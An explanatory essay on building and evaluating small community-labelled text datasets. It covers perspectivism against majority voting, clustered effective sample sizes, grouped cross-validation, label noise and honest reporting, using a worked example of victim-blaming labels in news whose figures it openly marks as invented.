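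Perspectivism, the opposing position, holds that people can differ for reasons that matter and that a dataset should keep their differences. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, gives an example from medicine, where one might expect a single correct answer. Thirteen experts diagnosed 427 X-ray or similar images with an agreement (alpha) of 0.76, yet none of them matched the majority on more than 89% of the images. In a study of emotion recognition, annotators on average agreed with the majority less than half the time, so the majority label described a viewpoint that hardly any annotator held.

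Fleisig and colleagues add that the word "bias" confuses the debate. An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may know more than the others. In the discussion of the Cuban article, one participant had to explain that a *batey* is a poor communal settlement. The others needed that explanation to see what the article implied about the people who live there, so a vote taken beforehand would have gone against the one participant who understood it.

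High agreement can also have bad causes. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answer they think the client wants because an unusual answer may cost them money. Gao and colleagues paid per article, not by agreement, which removes that particular pressure.

The hardest problem for perspectivism is telling a minority view from a careless answer, since both look like a label that differs from the rest. Fleisig and colleagues, who favour perspectivism, accept that it will see little use without other ways to check quality. Knowing who the annotators are helps only partly. Fleisig and colleagues cite one study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken one at a time, did not predict disagreement well, and another in which race did but gender and education did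 not. A practical objection is that most models have to give a single answer, and most perspectivist papers still score their models against the majority label.

Some checks do not depend on agreement between annotators. A team can include a few items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them, and review the labels of anyone who gets them wrong. It can also give each annotator 20 or 30 of their own items again some weeks later. If they repeat an unusual label, they probably mean it, but random changes add noise. Asking for a short reason with each label also helps, because others can examine the reason.

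*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model which assumes that each group of annotators has its own right answer for each item, and that each annotator gives the group's answer except when careless. In simulations, where each annotator's true reliability was known, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one right answer for everybody. On real data, classifiers trained on the new model's labels were better at predicting different groups' judgements of politeness, but not of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think this is because people's views of offensiveness in that dataset did not divide along the groups they had used.

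Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak form of perspectivism, which gathers many opinions and then settles on one label, from a strong form, which keeps every label through training and testing. Small projects can choose between the two for each category. There is one right answer to whether an article gives a helpline number, and a second reader will catch most mistakes. Deciding whether an article strips a victim of agency takes judgement, so the team should store each person's label separately, even if it later needs a single one. This takes little extra work, and the individual labels can't be recovered from a majority vote.

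### What a majority vote assumes

The usual argument for majority voting is that the majority is right more often than a single annotator. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512 for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384 for exactly two). With five such annotators, it is right 94.2% of the time.

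The calculation fails when most annotators get the same items wrong. Suppose each annotator is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 20% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Annotators' mistakes | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all items equally hard | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| A fifth of the items mislead most people | 80% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

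When some items mislead most annotators, extra votes make a wrong majority more likely on those items and help little on the easy ones, which were nearly always labelled correctly already. Hostile comments in coded language are a plausible example, because only the people they target may recognise the code. Anything that leads annotators to make the same mistakes has this effect, including labels suggested by a model and workshops where annotators discuss the categories. Annotators who have talked through the categories together will agree more often, but their votes are less independent, so a second or third vote adds less information.

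The calculation also loses its meaning when no single answer is right. An annotator who is "right 80% of the time" then only agrees with some chosen standard that often, and the vote measures which view is more common among the people the project recruited.

Three or five votes are too few to show which label the wider community favours. If the community were evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, five annotators would still be unanimous one time in 16. Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for such questions, so that a clear majority can be distinguished from chance. With 12 annotators, an evenly divided community would produce a split of 10 to 2 or wider only about 4% of the time.

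### More articles or more readers?

A project with a fixed number of readings can spread them over many articles or have several people read each one. For training data, more articles are usually better. The table applies the earlier rule for random errors to 600 readings by annotators who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Under that rule, n labels with a fraction ε wrong are equivalent to about n(1 − 2ε)² correct ones.

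| Articles | Readers per article | Correct labels after voting | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 80% | 216 |
| 200 | 3 | 89.6% | 125 |
| 120 | 5 | 94.2% | 94 |

Having several people vote on each label makes it better, but their time is better used labeling new articles, unless the team has too few articles to keep its readers busy. A team with only 200 suitable articles gains nothing from the first row of the table and should have people read each article again.

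Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, cite earlier research that gives the same advice for training data, but they reach a different conclusion for test data. They simulated ratings modelled on real collections of toxic and offensive comments, then compared an ideal model with a slightly worse one by how far each model's answers lay from the average human rating. With 1,000 comments, they needed at least 25 ratings per comment to show a significant difference, and 5 to 10 were too few. An average of five ratings is a rough estimate of what people think, with a typical error of 0.45 times the standard deviation of individual ratings. An average of 25 has less than half that error.

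The answer depended on the measure. When the researchers only counted the comments on which one model came closer than the other, more comments with fewer ratings each worked better. The simulation is also limited because Homan and colleagues chose the shapes of the rating distributions by eye and treated all ratings as independent, although in practice one person rates many comments.

The required 25,000 ratings are far beyond a participatory project. Gao and colleagues collected 434 readings, less than 2% of that number, so a dataset of this size could reveal only large differences between models. The team could still use it, to some extent, both to train a model and to measure agreement if it divides the readings. Three people could read each of 100 randomly chosen articles, and one person could read each of another 134. The team could then train on all 234 articles, and use the 100 to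 measure agreement and keep the range of opinion. It should vary which three people share an article, since otherwise it will only learn how well one group of three agrees.

### How many people a minority view needs

In a simulation by Ivey and colleagues, a minority group disagreed with the majority on a fifth of the items, and annotators gave careless answers about 10% of the time. Assuming that the minority always shared the majority's true opinion would therefore have been right 80% of the time. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, the statistical model needed five labels per item to recover the minority's opinion with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item.

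Much of the difficulty is that often nobody from a small group sees a given item. If a tenth of the annotators belong to the group, five chosen at random will include none of its members 59% of the time.

One person's opinion is also a poor guide to a group's. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos studied how many annotators are needed to attribute disagreement to differences between groups, such as men and women. Their estimates became steadier as the number of annotators per comment grew, with little further gain beyond 20. Many language datasets have only three to five. The figure of 20 rests largely on two related datasets of chatbot conversations, the only ones they know of with so many annotators per item. Using 20 annotators is also of limited help with very small groups, because a random 20 would include three or more people from a group that makes up a tenth of the pool only about a third of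 the time.

Pooling labels from many items to get round the shortage can hide differences between groups, because opposite differences can cancel. Suppose women find one comment toxic and men do not, and the reverse holds for another comment. Each comment divides the sexes completely, but in the pooled labels men and women have the same average and both groups look internally divided. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore measure the split within each comment and then average across comments. Their findings about particular groups need checking, because their formula gives a positive score to a group that is divided within itself, but they describe such a group's score as negative.

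Choosing which annotators read each article takes far fewer readings than adding annotators at random. With 434 readings, 20 random annotators per article would cover only 21 articles. To learn how Mexican participants see the coverage of killings linked to drug trafficking, researchers can send each article on the subject to three Mexican readers and three readers from elsewhere, and cover about 72. Six readings are too few to establish the group's opinion of any one article. If two of the three Mexican readers call an article stigmatising, the share of Mexican participants who would say so could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths. Across 72 articles, however, researchers can measure how often the two sets of readers differ and ask them why.

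## How should a model built on a few hundred community labels be assessed?

Gao and colleagues had 28 people label news articles on their own, which produced about 434 readings. They did not build a model, but the size of their project makes a good test case. Suppose that 28 annotators each label different articles, 434 in all, and mark 108 of them as blaming the victim. The team fits a linear classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained language model and tests it by cross-validation, so every article gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it. All the results for this model are invented.

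| | Annotator marked the article | Annotator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 70 | 49 |
| Model did not flag it | 38 | 277 |

The model's labels match the annotators' on 347 articles, an accuracy of 80%. It flags 70 of the 108 articles that the annotators marked, a recall of 65%. The annotators marked 70 of the 119 articles it flags, a precision of 59%.

### How much 434 related articles are worth

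Two articles that the same person labelled are not independent evidence. If the model agrees with one annotator's reading of the category and not with another's, its successes and failures come in clusters. Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, m the number of articles per annotator, and ρ the correlation between results for the same annotator. The sum of one annotator's results then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent articles. The effective sample size is therefore

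n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 434, m = 15.5 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 434/2.45, or about 177. At an accuracy of 80%, even a correlation of 0.1 means the model's accuracy typically varies by about 13 points from one annotator to the next.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (June 2026), Anglin studied the same problem for texts that share an author. In the simulations, 5 to 50 people produced about 30 texts each, the true score was 90%, and ρ was about 0.11. The 95% intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true score only about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size in the ordinary formula corrected most of this shortfall. A further correction for the small number of people multiplies the effective size by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's distribution with one degree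 of freedom fewer than there are people. For 28 people, t is 2.05, so an effective size of 177 becomes 162.

Anglin offers no evidence on the usual values of ρ, and a team can estimate it only roughly from 28 people, so it is safer to show how the result depends on ρ. The table gives Wilson intervals for the illustrative model. Every row but the first includes the correction for the number of people.

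| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | 95% interval for an accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent articles) | 434 | 76–83% |
| 0.05 | 252 | 74–85% |
| 0.1 | 177 | 73–85% |
| 0.2 | 111 | 71–87% |

The formula also overestimates the effective size when some annotators label far more articles than others, because one prolific person's habits then affect a large part of the collection. In Gao and colleagues' project, the totals per annotator ran from 1 to 60. If the standard deviation of those totals was 15, the average article shared its annotator with about 29 others rather than 14.5. With ρ at 0.1, the effective size falls to about 111, the same as if the totals were equal and ρ were 0.2.

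Each additional article labelled by the same person adds less information. If the 28 annotators each labelled twice as many articles, the effective size would rise from 177 to 217, whereas it would rise to 354 if 28 new people did the extra work. With ρ at 0.1, the effective size for 28 annotators cannot exceed 280 independent articles, however many they label.

### Keeping people, outlets and regions together

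Cross-validation has to keep the same groups together. Suppose one annotator marks 60% of her articles and another marks 20%, because they read the definition differently, and each labels news from her own country. A model that only recognises the country from place names can answer "yes" to everything from the first and "no" to everything from the second. If both labelled the same number of articles, the model is right 70% of the time, against 60% for always answering "no". It has learned nothing about victim-blaming, and its advantage disappears with a new annotator who applies the definition differently. A random split hides this because it puts articles from both annotators in both the training and test sets.

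The team should therefore hold out whole annotators, for example five or six of the 28 in each of five folds. It should also hold out whole outlets, because a model can recognise their house style, and whole regions, because their customs differ on matters such as naming the victim. Reports of the same killing should be in the same fold, and so should two annotators who labelled articles from the same outlet. If these links would put nearly all the data in one fold, the team can run one cross-validation that holds out annotators and another that holds out outlets, and report both. If it chooses settings inside the folds, as in nested cross-validation, it should group the data the same way there.

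Anglin allows one exception. If the team will only apply the model to texts from people already in the collection, the model can legitimately learn their habits, and the right test splits each person's texts between the training and test sets. The exception does not cover a tool for journalists in general.

Some community datasets have too few groups to hold any out for testing. For *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with civil society groups to collect 3,022 online posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, labelled for gender-based violence. Each language had two annotators and an expert who settled disagreements, so the scores for each language measure agreement with three people. All the annotators were women and native speakers, and the researchers list as a limitation that the labels don't include the views of other gender and sexual minorities.

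Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, collected 276 annotations of prejudice against disabled people from 110 disabled participants. The number of annotators is large, but there were only seven short stories, one for each type of disability, and each participant annotated only the story about their own. A test of a classifier on new stories would therefore have only seven independent cases. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the small scale, that a language model wrote the stories, and that every participant had a university degree.

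Resampling must also account for the groups. The ordinary bootstrap draws individual articles, which breaks up the clusters and makes the intervals too narrow. The cluster bootstrap draws 28 annotators with replacement and keeps all the articles of each one drawn. The hierarchical bootstrap then also redraws articles within each chosen annotator. Anglin improved both by adding an imaginary person with one right and one wrong result, which makes the interval more stable when scores are high and there are few people. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the improved cluster version covered the true score 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical version 94.7%. With about three texts each, the cluster version was accurate and the hierarchical interval was wider than necessary. The average here, 15.5 articles per annotator, lies between Anglin's two cases, so the wider hierarchical interval is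 safer. Both intervals leave out some of the variation from retraining.

### Planning for a rare category

Before it starts labelling, a team should decide how many positive examples it needs. Anglin's planning figure for estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 points is 99 positive cases, or 396 texts if a quarter of them are positive. It assumes a 90% interval and independent texts. The usual 95% interval requires 138 positive cases, or 552 texts. If the model's recall is only 80%, that interval requires 243 positive cases. The illustrative project has 108 positive cases, but they average nearly four per annotator. With ρ at 0.1, they give about as much precision as 84 independent cases.

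Most of the twenty or so practices on Gao and colleagues' list are probably much rarer than one article in four.

| Share of articles in the category | Positives among 434 | Articles needed for 138 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 108 | 552 |
| 10% | 43 | 1,380 |
| 5% | 22 | 2,760 |
| 2% | 9 | 6,900 |

If a model found 20 of the 22 positives in the third row, its recall would be 91%, with an interval from 72% to 97% before accounting for clustering.

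Random sampling can be impractical for very rare categories. Zhang and colleagues found only 17 instances of gender-based violence in an earlier collection of 45,000 posts from Kenya. At that rate, finding 138 positives would take about 365,000 posts. Projects therefore search for positives. Zhang and colleagues gathered reports through messaging apps, searched X for keywords and used active learning, and about 42% of the posts in their experiments were positive. Gao and colleagues' participants noticed a shortage of responsible reporting and searched for more examples.

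Such a collection can still be used to measure recall, provided the search did not favour obvious cases, but precision changes with the share of positives. The illustrative model wrongly flags 49 of 326 unmarked articles, or 15%. If only 5% of ordinary news articles blame the victim, the model would correctly flag 3.2% of all articles and wrongly flag 14.3%, so precision would fall from 59% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues saw a drop of this kind when they tested existing detection systems, whose average F1 was 0.675 on the new collection and 0.202 on older ones where about 7% of posts were positive.

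### What wrong labels do to the score

A test score measures agreement with the labels, and some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90% of articles and a tenth of the yes-or-no labels are wrong, independently of the model. The two agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so the measured accuracy is 82%. In general, with true accuracy a and a share e of wrong labels,

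measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

Solving for a gives (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e). If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the illustrative model's measured accuracy of 80% would correspond to a true accuracy of 87.5%, and its interval of 73–85% would become 79–94%.

The team can estimate e by having a second person label some of the articles without seeing the first label. If two people each mislabel a tenth of articles, independently of each other, they disagree on 18%. If the second person labels 100 articles and 18 labels differ, the true rate of disagreement could be from 12% to 27%. This puts e between 6% and 16%, and the model's accuracy between 84% and 94%, before counting the uncertainty in the 80%.

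Random labeling errors do the most damage to rare categories. If 5% of articles are truly positive and a tenth of all labels are wrong, 4.5% of articles are correctly labeled "yes" and 9.5% are wrongly labeled "yes". A perfect model would then have a measured recall of 32%. With the same share of errors, the illustrative project's true recall would be about 90%, not 65%.

The correction fails if the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. If the annotators mislabel 10% of articles and the model repeats exactly those errors, its measured accuracy is 100% but its true accuracy is 90%. Shared training sessions or suggestions from a language model could produce such errors. When labels are a matter of judgement, there may be no wrong label. Agreement between Smith and colleagues' participants was only 0.18 to 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators. A team with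 labels like these should report its score as agreement with the annotators, without correction.

### Would more labelling pay?

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes with the number of training examples. To produce one, the team trains on progressively smaller shares of its data and tests each time on the same held-out articles. *Validation of genetic variants from NGS data using deep convolutional neural networks* (Vaisband, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) reports a learning curve for a model that separates real mutations in mouse leukaemia from sequencing errors. The researchers started with 2,085 labelled candidates and repeatedly cut the set by a factor of √2. Performance fell gradually until about 500 candidates remained, then steeply.

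That threshold may not apply to other projects. Vaisband and colleagues trained their network from random weights, and a classifier built on pretrained features usually needs fewer examples. The candidates were not independent, because they came from 40 tumours, of which 29 were transplants from other mice. The researchers also cross-validated within each reduced set, so the test data shrank along with the training data and the results for the smallest sets are the least certain.

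To look beyond the data, a team can fit a curve such as

error(n) = c + b × n^(−k),

where c is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. Under this curve, each doubling of n brings a fixed fraction of the previous doubling's gain. Suppose the illustrative model scores 72% when it trains on the articles of a fifth of the annotators (87 articles) and 80% with four fifths (347). The forecast then depends heavily on the score at the middle size of 174.

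| Accuracy with 174 articles | Forecast for 694 | Forecast for 1,388 | With unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | No limit below 100% |
| 76.5% | 82.7% | 84.8% | 92% |
| 77.5% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 82% |

Changing one measurement by 1.5 points shifts the forecast for the next doubling of labels by 3 points and makes the long-range forecast useless. Each measured accuracy has a typical error of about 3 points at an effective sample size of 177. Some of that error cancels because all the models are tested on the same articles, but not enough to tell the rows apart. The team can repeat the fit on bootstrap samples of annotators and publish the range of forecasts for one doubling, but a forecast for four times as many labels would be guesswork.

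A learning curve may level off because the model has learned what it can or because errors in the test labels are holding the score down. If a tenth of those labels are wrong, even a perfect model cannot score above 90%. Building the curve by dropping whole annotators shows what recruiting more people might add, while dropping some articles from every annotator shows what more work by the same people might add.

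### Baselines and small groups

The simplest baseline for the illustrative model always answers "no" and agrees with the annotators on 326 of 434 articles (75%). The model is right on 70 articles that this baseline gets wrong, and wrong on 49 that the baseline gets right. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, and clustering weakens the evidence further. Accuracy alone therefore does not establish that the model is better than a constant answer, though the model's recall shows that it has learned something. A more demanding baseline would be a list of phrases that participants consider victim-blaming, applied to the same articles.

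Simple rules can be nearly as accurate as a network. In Vaisband and colleagues' study, a published set of rules with loosened thresholds reached an accuracy of 94.1%, against 96.8% for the network. With their default settings, the rules reached only 89.9% and missed 29% of the real mutations, but 98.6% of the mutations they accepted were real, compared with 95.3% for the network. A laboratory that mainly wants to avoid false alarms might prefer the rules with their default settings.

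Subgroups quickly become too small to give reliable results. Among the Swahili posts that Zhang and colleagues took from older collections, the test set had three positives. The existing systems found none and the retrained ones found two. The Wilson interval for two out of three runs from 21% to 94%. On 13 Swahili posts that exposed someone's private details, retraining cut the share missed from 62% to 31%, a difference of four posts. Even if the retrained model made no new mistakes on the other nine, the p-value would be 0.125.

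Finding no significant difference between groups does not show that they are equal. Vaisband and colleagues tested whether accuracy differed between kinds of mutation, found no significant difference, and inferred that the model performs equally well on all of them. If there were 12 kinds, and accuracy on one with 50 examples were 90% instead of 97%, a test with their correction for multiple comparisons would miss the difference about six times in ten.

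In the illustration, ten of the 28 annotators work in English, as in Gao and colleagues' project. If they account for 39 of the marked articles and the model finds 25, its recall is 64%, with an interval of roughly 45% to 80%. The team can publish the result as "25 of 39", with the number of annotators. It should not publish scores for single countries, which may have one or two annotators each. If a subgroup matters to the community, the team needs to set a recruitment target for it from the start.

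### Letting participants review the errors

Participants can say which errors matter, which can't be determined from a score alone. Zhang and colleagues sorted errors by type of harm and found that their retrained models missed fewer attacks but flagged many harmless posts about women. In French, the multilingual model wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless posts about gender. In one of these posts, a woman wrote that a man had taken her for a *go facile*, African French slang for a promiscuous woman. She was using the term in a reclaimed way.

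Smith and colleagues offer a way to organise such a review. More than a hundred disabled people who had not written the annotations judged two sets, one based on the annotators' work and one by GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. They rated separately whether each marked phrase was a problem, whether the explanation was sound and whether the suggested rewording worked. Agreement averaged 72% for both sets. Overall, 44% preferred the AI's set, mostly for its clarity and consistent format, and 23% preferred the people's. In their comments, the reviewers pointed out faults that the ratings did not show, such as a rewrite that removed a character's deafness from the story. GPT-4o also drafted summaries of the annotators' explanations, which the researchers then edited, so the comparison is not purely between people and machine.

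For the illustrative model, participants could review the 87 articles on which the model and the annotator disagree. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, about 38 of the 87 would be the annotator's mistakes. But reviewing only disagreements can never lower the model's score, since every changed label turns a model error into a correct answer. The team should therefore mix in a random sample of articles on which the model and the annotator agreed, and hide both their labels from the reviewers.

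### The case for building no model

*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) argues that the capacity to build language models has outgrown the supply of people who can judge them. It calls the resulting friction the "Annotation Scarcity Paradox", which covers annotators, linguistic expertise, community participation and a say in whose knowledge counts. Fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any benchmark. The common substitutes for human judges also have weaknesses. Language models used as judges lack data on the same languages, and large volunteer campaigns lose volunteers and over-represent speakers abroad or online. Statistical methods for picking the most informative test items need an initial pool of labels.

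The survey is narrative, written by an active member of the African-language research community, and covers Africa more fully than other regions. Marivate presents its practical advice as a practitioner's reflections, which others should test. Even so, the argument suggests that the project could keep all 434 of its careful labels as a test set instead of splitting them between training and testing, because existing language models can attempt the task from a written definition without training labels. The community would then learn whether tools that others already use work on its news.

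The labels may also be useful without a model. Marivate recommends building one thoroughly checked dataset that a community owns and that serves a local need. One aim of Gao and colleagues' project was to learn where AI would be unwelcome or useless. Even without a classifier, the project's labelled articles could support training for journalists or a complaint to a newspaper.

Zhang and colleagues consider automation necessary because of the volume of online posts. Smith and colleagues point out that relying on disabled people to correct everyone else's language burdens them unfairly. Marivate also warns against letting ethical difficulty stop such work. The best test is a standard that participants set before anyone sees the results. If they require at least half of a tool's flags on ordinary news to be right, the project should not release the illustrative model as an automatic flagging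 tool, because only about 18% of its flags would be right, or 27% after correcting for a tenth of the labels being wrong.

### What the project could publish

Any statement should say who the annotators were. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects that involved the people affected and found that most recruited through organisations, social media and similar channels, and that many left out the details. People recruited this way are not a random sample of a community. Marivate would add the annotators' pay and the disagreements between them. With the invented figures, the illustrative project could defend these sentences:

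Twenty-eight paid journalists and activists, recruited through partner organisations, labelled 434 news articles for victim-blaming. They do not represent all journalists, activists or readers. On articles from annotators whose labels it had not trained on, the model agreed with the annotator 80% of the time (95% interval 73–85%, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same annotator). Always answering "no" would have agreed 75% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. The model flagged 119 articles, including 70 of the 108 that annotators had marked. It therefore found 65% of the marked articles (interval 54–75%), and 59% of its flags matched the annotators' labels (interval 48–69%). Participants searched for examples, so victim-blaming is more common in this collection than in ordinary news. If one ordinary article in 20 contains it, fewer than one flag in five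 would be right. Two people disagreed on 18 of the 100 articles that both read, so the scores measure agreement with individual annotators, and the model's accuracy against a settled judgement may be higher or lower. Twice as many labels might raise agreement by one to four points, but the data do not support a forecast beyond that or a separate score for any country. The project does not recommend using this model to flag articles automatically. Participants decide who may use the labels, and the dataset keeps each person's label separate.
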